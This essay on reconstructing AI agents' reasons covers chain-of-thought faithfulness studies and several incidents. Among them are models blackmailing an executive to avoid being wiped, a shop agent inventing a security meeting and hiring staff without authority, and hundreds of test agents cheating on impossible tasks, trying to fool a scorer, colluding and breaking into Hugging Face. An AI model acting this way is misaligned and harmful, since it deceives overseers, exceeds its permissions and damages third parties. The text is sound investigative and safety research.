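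Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy differed greatly between the two questions and its answers to similar questions were biased towards yes or no. They counted 13.5 percent of pairs as unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, and only two pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This kind of contradiction was already rare in the better reasoning models of early 2025.

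The contradictions do not prove that the models fixed their answers first. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then produce the answer. They thought a prior bias was more likely, partly because they could detect some of it in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

Other researchers rely mainly on such detection. They train a probe, a small program that tries to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal states partway through the reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, a reasoning model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They also cut the reasoning short and made the models answer immediately. For comparison, another model read the partial text and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet.

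On MMLU, a set of questions that mostly require recall, probes could predict the answer well before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once a probe was confident cut the text by up to 80 percent with similar accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the reader of the text both started near chance and improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, and stopping early cut only about 30 percent of the text. The models seem to have needed much more of their written reasoning for the hard questions than for the easy ones.

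Choosing an action resembles signing a lease more than answering a quiz does. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models would call a tool, such as a search engine, or reply without one. Probes predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time.

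They then altered the internal states to push the models towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. An unrelated push reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. The model originally explained that it could not play music. After the push, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

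The model appears to have made up reasons for a choice the experimenters imposed. However, they kept altering its internal states while it wrote, so the alterations could have changed its reasoning, which then led to the tool call. The early predictions are also less impressive if the request itself makes the choice obvious, as when a user asks for a song and the model has no tool for playing one.

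*Why2Speak* (2026) helps with this problem by comparing probes with a prediction based on the text alone, for decisions by a system that could act or abstain. The text-only prediction scored 0.631 on the same scale. The probes scored only slightly higher, at 0.64 to 0.68, through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end. They found no sign of an early decision in this case, although one could have existed in a form they missed.

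A probe may also detect the next word instead of a settled answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several possible answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6 percent of the time, while another, trained to find the model's eventual answer, performed only slightly better than chance. But with a larger model and MMLU questions, probes detected the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. So the early answers that Boppana and colleagues found on easy questions may well be real, though a successful probe doesn't by itself show that a model has decided.

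Reasoning can be faithful even if the decision came before it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and checked whether the answer still changed. Once the answer stopped changing, they called the remaining reasoning post-hoc, but they noted that it could still be faithful. Similarly, the warehouse manager may have known he would sign as soon as he saw the empty building, because pallets were blocking his aisles. If he then wrote an email about the pallets, it still gave his reason, even though he had already decided.

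### Taking one reason away

A single transcript can't show whether a stated reason mattered, because the model might have reached the same decision after writing something else. Macar and colleagues therefore test a reason by resampling, in which the model writes the rest of its reasoning again many times from a chosen point.

Suppose that before signing the lease, the agent wrote, "A second site would also protect us from floods." To find out whether this sentence mattered, an investigator could take these steps:

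1. She restores everything the agent had read and written up to that sentence.
2. She has the model continue from there many times, and keeps the runs in which the next sentence has a different meaning.
3. If the flood argument returns later in a run, she cuts the text at that point and has the model continue again, until the argument stays away.
4. She counts how often the agent signs without the argument, and compares this with runs that keep the original sentence.

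The third step matters because models often restate an idea after it is removed, so a test that skips this step can make an important reason look unimportant. Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of times it must be removed before the model stops restating its idea.

The following numbers are invented. They show how many times out of 100 the agent signs the lease when the investigator tests two of its stated reasons:

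| Stated reason | Sentence kept | Sentence removed once | Idea absent throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from floods | 88 | 87 | 86 |
| Blocked aisles | 88 | 79 | 31 |

With 100 runs in each condition, chance could easily produce a gap of two. The flood sentence may be true, but there is no sign that it affected the lease. The blocked aisles made a large difference. The investigator would have missed most of it if she had removed them only once, because the agent usually noticed them again.

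Macar and colleagues had six kinds of outcome to compare, so they used Kullback–Leibler divergence. They added up *p* × log(*p*/*q*) across the outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's probability without the reason and *q* is its probability with it. The result is zero if removing the reason doesn't change the probabilities. For the blocked aisles in the table, using natural logarithms, it is 0.31 × ln(0.31/0.88) + 0.69 × ln(0.69/0.12), or about 0.88. For floods, it is about 0.002.

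### What the models wrote about survival

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a fictional scenario that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. In it, a model working as a company's email assistant reads emails showing that the company will wipe it at five o'clock and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him, and some of those first write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

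Removing statements about self-preservation from the models' reasoning barely changed whether they resorted to blackmail (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003), although a reader would naturally take survival to be the motive. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The researchers tested four reasoning models, using 20 chains of thought from each that had ended in blackmail and 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation were also the easiest kind to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts.

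Macar and colleagues think the self-preservation statements work more like rationalizations than causes. But they describe this as a null finding, which does not settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Even after the researchers removed every sentence about survival from the reasoning, the news of the wipe was still in the inbox, and the models could have responded to it without mentioning it again. The larger effect of planning sentences is also limited evidence about the models' reasons, because a model that has written out how to threaten someone has already started doing it, and the plan does not explain why.

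An investigator could separate these possibilities by also changing the inbox. If the model stopped blackmailing when she deleted the emails about the wipe, but continued when she removed only the sentences about survival from its reasoning, then the threat of being wiped mattered and the stated concern about survival did not. Similarly, deleting the rent-free offer from the listing would test whether the offer itself affected the agent's decision, while resampling tests the effect of what the agent wrote about it.

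Investigators can also change a reason instead of removing it, but the new sentence has to be something the model could plausibly have written. Blackmail rates changed little when Macar and colleagues inserted doubts or ethical objections they had written themselves. The rates changed much more when they used objections that the model had produced at that point, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail disappeared. The main drawback of resampling is that testing every sentence in one long transcript can take thousands of runs.

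### Tasks too hard to do without writing

The best reply to these doubts is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out the steps. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, suggests thinking of the chain of thought less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper may not be trying to explain anything, but their written steps still show how they did it.

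Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Gemini models in 2025. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) extended the test to 11 models from six families. Some hints stated a wrong answer directly. Others required a calculation, for example (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by four. If the letters are numbered from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the remainder is 2 and the hint points to option C.

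With simple hints, every model chose the wrong answer without disclosing the hint more often than it chose that answer when given no hint, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed these hints usually wrote out the calculation. This is encouraging, but the models may have ignored some of the harder hints because they could not decode them or did not try.

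Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Most of the models needed a chain of thought to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could have decoded a hint silently, they usually mentioned it, concealing it in fewer than 30 percent of cases for every combination of model and task. Dhoot warns that models could stop mentioning hints if developers trained them in ways that rewarded evading monitors.

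The reply works better for calculations than for motives. An agent that compares three leases over five years may have to write down the rents, and an investigator can use them to see how it reached the totals. But the agent needs no written steps to prefer the first listing or to follow a recommendation from the boss. These influences resemble the simple hints, which models often followed without mentioning.

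Developers' reports from 2026 also suggest that chains of thought may be getting less informative. OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model in September, and the model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

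OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the models to try. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that require less reasoning, which would fit Dhoot's results.

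Fewer tasks could also require models to write out their reasoning if models can do more of the work before writing each word. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which let a model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

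## What have investigators recovered about why AI-run operations acted as they did?

In the spring of 2025, an AI agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius was a copy of the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, filled the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money and how Claudius, for about a day, wrote as if it were human.

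On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

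Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its internal notes describe a meeting with security in which it was told that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. No such meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Much of this fits Weick's cycle. The staff's objections interrupted Claudius, and it had to explain its own odd claims and emails. It picked out one cue, the date, and settled on an interpretation that made its behaviour look sensible. It saved that interpretation in its notes and carried on working. The account was plausible but false, and nothing like it appears before 1 April.

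Unlike the wholesaler's directors, who reinterpreted a real lease, Claudius invented an event and recorded it in its notes. Private notes written by a participant on the day are usually good evidence, so an auditor who found these a year later might well trust them more than a public statement. To discover the mistake, she would have to ask the security team or check another record that Claudius had not written.

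Anthropic does not know what set off the confusion or how Claudius recovered. The April Fool's story may have ended the episode, or Claudius may have written it while recovering for some other reason. An investigator could test this by restoring the text from just before Claudius noticed the date, changing the date to 8 April, and running Claudius from that point many times. If Claudius recovered just as often, the story probably did not cause the recovery. The story had some truth to it, because parts of the experiment did mislead Claudius. For example, Claudius was using Slack but had been told in its instructions that it was using email.

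Claudius adopted and dropped reasons easily. When an employee asked why it offered a 25 percent staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, it called this an excellent point. It later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. On Salancik's theory, announcing a decision publicly should make people slower to back down. An announcement could have that effect on Claudius only if it was still in the text Claudius was working from, and Anthropic lists memory among Claudius's main weaknesses.

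### A chief executive nobody elected

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), covers a later phase with newer models and better tools. The shop now had an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius to "execute with discipline". Cash refused more than a hundred requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

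Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash. Someone who read only Cash's messages might have credited the profit to its discipline. Researchers who study letters to shareholders can seldom compare an executive's words with every transaction behind them.

Claudius also announced a decision that nobody had made. Staff were voting on a name for the AI chief executive, and an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it, then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted this and announced that Mihir himself was now the chief executive. The project's human overseers had to give the job back to Cash.

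On another occasion, a staff member reported thefts from the fridge, and Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. A colleague replied that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum. Claudius answered that the offer "would need CEO approval anyway". Cash did tell Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions. If that rule was already in force, the rule Claudius cited was real but had not stopped it from opening negotiations.

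One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. People wrote the procedures after watching the first phase go wrong. An investigator who wanted to know why Claudius now quoted higher prices would find the reason in its instructions, but would have to look in other people's records to learn why those instructions were written.

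Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna, also based on Claude, in charge of a real store in San Francisco with two human employees. The founders say they monitor every interaction (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of a policy it had written.

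That policy predates the dismissal, so an investigator searching Luna's files would find a reason that existed beforehand. But Luna had forgotten the policy and began to apply it only after the reminder. An investigator who missed the reminder would give Luna too much credit for following its own rules.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, tried to reconstruct what the agents did and why. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026.

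OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, a flaw the test's designers did not intend. Agents given these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

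OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store and could see traces of each other there. On 8 July, one agent left a request for help in the store. Others replied, and the store became a message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

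Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. For most of the agents, they could read what the agent wrote to itself before each action. When Diane Vaughan reconstructed the Challenger launch, she had to rely heavily on papers that NASA staff wrote for review meetings.

### A false belief that existed beforehand

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, which they could have submitted for a perfect score. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used any method other than exploiting the specified weakness, and many had read the ExploitGym paper. They concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI used no such scorer.

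Agents described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would trace how an agent got its flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag illegitimately, because they expected the scorer to find this in the agent's transcript. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some began looking for access to Hugging Face, hoping to find data there that would show how the scorer worked.

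The agent that founded the board told a newcomer about the strict scorer on 9 July, two days before the main attack. The belief therefore preceded the attack, and the agents planned their work around it. That makes it a motivating reason in the ordinary sense, except that "belief" here means only that agents wrote the claim down and acted on it. The agents were mistaken, as were the F-15 pilots over Iraq, but both had their reason before they acted.

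The agents already had everything they needed to pass the test, so an investigator who knew only how OpenAI actually scored it would not understand why they attacked. Their false belief about the scoring explains the attack, and investigators can find that belief only in the agents' own records.

The board did correct some of its other mistakes. When agents' working environments began to restart unexpectedly, several agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts with no shortage, and the board dropped that explanation. One agent then predicted the next wave of restarts from very little data, and others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

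The belief about the scorer was much harder to correct, because scoring happened only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Some agents left behind scripts to report on the scorer to the board. One script revealed the beginning of the scorer's start command, but no agent seems to have learned that nobody was reading the transcripts. The control-room operator began to doubt her diagnosis at the second tap, but the agents could act on their belief for days without any sign that it was wrong.

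### What agents wrote as they joined

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to understand the scorer, although the simplest explanation would be that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. The researchers had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents to see what each one wanted. These agents had joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

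| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
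| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts do little to distinguish the two explanations, because 89 agents also showed an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. When the AI readers had to name each agent's main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. This split is also uncertain, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to see how the scorer had judged them. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully.

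What the agents already knew is better evidence. They could generate the flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use to them, while a way to make a flag look honestly earned would have been very useful.

But many agents wrote vaguer reasons than "to understand the scorer." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. One agent, JAN183411, took control of a Hugging Face server and became a leading coordinator. It had reasoned that other agents' logs might be worth having even if all those agents had failed. That is a motivating reason, though a vague one, and summaries of the attack tend to make it sound more definite.

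The agents also recognized that they were acting outside their task. One wrote that the attack was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another identified malicious activity and did not join in. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

Sentences like these may or may not have caused the agents to continue. An investigator could test this by removing the remark about peers and having the agent continue from that point many times, as Macar and colleagues did with the blackmail transcripts. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

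### Did 700 agents have one reason?

In some ways the board resembled a firm. The founding agent handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer wrote that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and it sent other agents hundreds of assignments. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer.

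If delegation can make one person's reason the firm's reason, the coordinator's reasons might count as the group's reasons for the projects it assigned. But the coordinator was not a main organizer of the Hugging Face attack, and its hopes for the attack were unusual. It thought that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs the agents had to break into, and that agents could then replace those programs with easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when its helpers found no connection, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

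The agents did not decide together to attack, either. One of them found working credentials, and the next day it found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed the method and posted it, hundreds switched to the attack. More than 90 percent of those already established on the board joined, but only a quarter of the 100 joiners sampled mentioned an assignment or a division of labour.

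The agents had a common reason, or something close to it, but made no common decision, whereas the three directors who bought a smaller firm made one decision without a common reason. "They attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer" is probably true of most of the agents, and that reason existed before the attack, but the group did not adopt it by any procedure.

The agents knew about each other. They wrote of "peers" and a "collective", and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. Doerfler's two strangers in the park, who walk side by side without intending to walk together, are therefore not quite the right comparison. One researcher suggested that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain this behaviour. Such training would be a cause that no agent cited as its reason, like the rounding error in the wholesaler's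 ordering software.

The agreement among the agents is also weaker evidence than the same agreement among 97 managers who answered independently at different firms. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal model, and they had all read the same board. 97 near-identical agents reading each other's messages would probably give the same reason.

### How messages became facts

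When replies began to arrive, the agent that founded the board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but they were mostly responding to its board. It had changed its surroundings and then mistaken the change for an independent event, which is very close to what Weick meant by enactment.

Some conventions took hold by chance. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. It sent out instructions, and a few others began using its mailbox regularly. About eight hours after that, a third agent copied the format and, according to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, called it a "new convention".

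Agents had other conventions that carried authority, such as posting HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to stop a plan. Once, the agent in charge of a shared file went quiet and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, since only the owner was supposed to do so. It looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited and then acted in an emergency. The teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. The teammate had a reason before it acted, because the other agent's earlier improvisation had become a rule.

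Agents sometimes took silence as permission. One found credentials for a cloud service and noted that there were no holds and that the board did not prohibit using them. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the agent that had asked complied. In both cases, agents treated the board as entitled to decide, although no person had given it any authority.

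The most harmful convention was the label "poisoned". Because poisoned agents supposedly could not pass, others pressed them to volunteer for experiments that might end their runs. One agent with a very large remaining budget worried about wasting its chance, but agreed to sacrifice itself after others urged it to, reasoning that its prospects were perhaps "already near zero". It could probably have passed by submitting the flag it had seen.

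By then, the original guess about the scorer had become a status, "poisoned", that agents assigned to each other. An agent that joined late did not have to read the ExploitGym paper or consider whether the guess was right, because other agents told it who was poisoned and what followed from that. An investigator asking why it gave up its run could find a sincere reason in its transcript, written before it did so. To learn where that reason came from, she would have to trace it back several days and through several other agents.

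### What the investigators could not check

Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285. OpenAI had collected these by searching for signs of intrusion, so they were much more likely to show agents in the middle of the attack than agents doing something else, and they covered only about 30 percent of the agent activity related to the attack. For the researchers' third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had touched the board.

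The larger set changed their understanding. For example, they had assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, was a phase in some joint project, but it was part of an agent's name, usually the coordinator's. People read plans into events in this way when they already know that the events led to some outcome.

To see how complete the new set was, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI systems search for the agent that wrote each one. The search found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the set covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board and that most transcripts were missing small parts.

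Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small and obvious test. They found no sign that agents had tried to alter their chains of thought, which is some reason to trust the reasoning more than the recorded actions. But the search relied on AI readers that had missed other things.

OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so nobody could question it or rerun its decisions. This was presumably a sensible precaution, but it prevented the test that could best distinguish the reasons that led the agents to act from those that only appeared in their text.

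Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on copies of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One copy missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

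The AI readers' bias is more troubling for anyone trying to learn why an agent acted as it did. Wijk and colleagues found that the readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and described the change as harmless. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader that reviewed the case suggested that the first had perhaps made the behaviour sound *too* bad, partly because the agent had obtained approval from the board.

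A human historian can also become too sympathetic to her subjects, but an AI analyst may share habits of reasoning with the agent it studies because the same company trained both. An excuse that seemed natural to the agent when it acted may therefore seem natural to the analyst. The analyst would then present a justification as the motive, and nothing in its summary would look wrong.

People outside OpenAI can check very little of this. The company let the report quote only thirty extracts from chains of thought verbatim, so the rest are paraphrased, and it redacted some details to protect its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Andrew Brown's concern that the other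 purposes of public inquiries shape their reports applies here in a milder form.

### Which agent, and which step?

To explain why a group of agents did something, an investigator often has to find out first which agent did it, so that she knows whose reasons to look for. Suppose the wholesaler had one agent to count stock, one to look for buildings and one to approve spending, and they leased a building the firm didn't need. The first may have miscounted the pallets, the second may have exaggerated the shortage, or the third may have approved the lease without reading the file.

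Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how well language models can identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive wrong step. The best of their three methods identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step only 14.2 percent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

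Neither OpenAI's o1 nor DeepSeek R1, both leading reasoning models in early 2025, was good enough for practical use in identifying which action caused a failure. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figures are a better guide to the difficulty of the task than to what current systems can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far newer model, traced 93 of 100 messages to the action that produced them, but that is much easier than deciding which action caused a failure.

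There may not always be one right answer to who or what caused a failure. The attack on Hugging Face depended on the agent that founded the board, the one that found the credentials, those that organized the others, and the people who gave thousands of agents impossible tasks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a benchmark for attributing failures from several perspectives, which seems closer to how such cases work. Even a correct attribution doesn't explain why an agent acted, since we can know which agent found the credentials without knowing what it wanted them for.

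### Records left by people and by agents

An AI-run organization can keep far more complete records than a human one. The wholesaler's minutes would leave out most of what the directors said, and nobody could recover what the warehouse manager was thinking in the aisle. If agents ran the firm, their transcripts could include every message and action, and a chain of thought for each decision. The records would still lack anything the agents never put into words or the firm chose not to store.

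Investigators sometimes can't be sure of the order of events, which they need to know to tell whether a reason came before or after an act. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The sequence within one transcript is usually clear, but it may be impossible to tell which of two agents had an idea first.

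Investigators can rerun an agent's decision, which they can't do with a manager's. For a single agent like Claudius, they need little more than the stored text and the same model. Rerunning the message board would be much harder, because one different reply on the first evening could have led hundreds of agents to act differently. Investigators would also need a stand-in for Hugging Face, because attacking the company again would be unethical.

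The volume of the records also limits their use. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only one million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute full-time would need roughly thirty years to finish them. Vaughan could spend years reading NASA's documents herself, but investigators of a large group of agents will mostly read what another AI system has written about them.

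Agents depend on summaries too. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius kept notes and relied on them for later decisions. If nobody had told it otherwise, it would have treated the meeting with security as something that had happened. Managers also forget meetings and trust the minutes, but they can usually ask colleagues who attended.

The founder of the message board gave its successor a file of findings. In the investigators' paraphrase, the successor wrote that it did not need to check one matter because the founder already had. The founder also passed on the claim about the strict scorer. Another agent lost part of its history when its environment restarted, and then found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.
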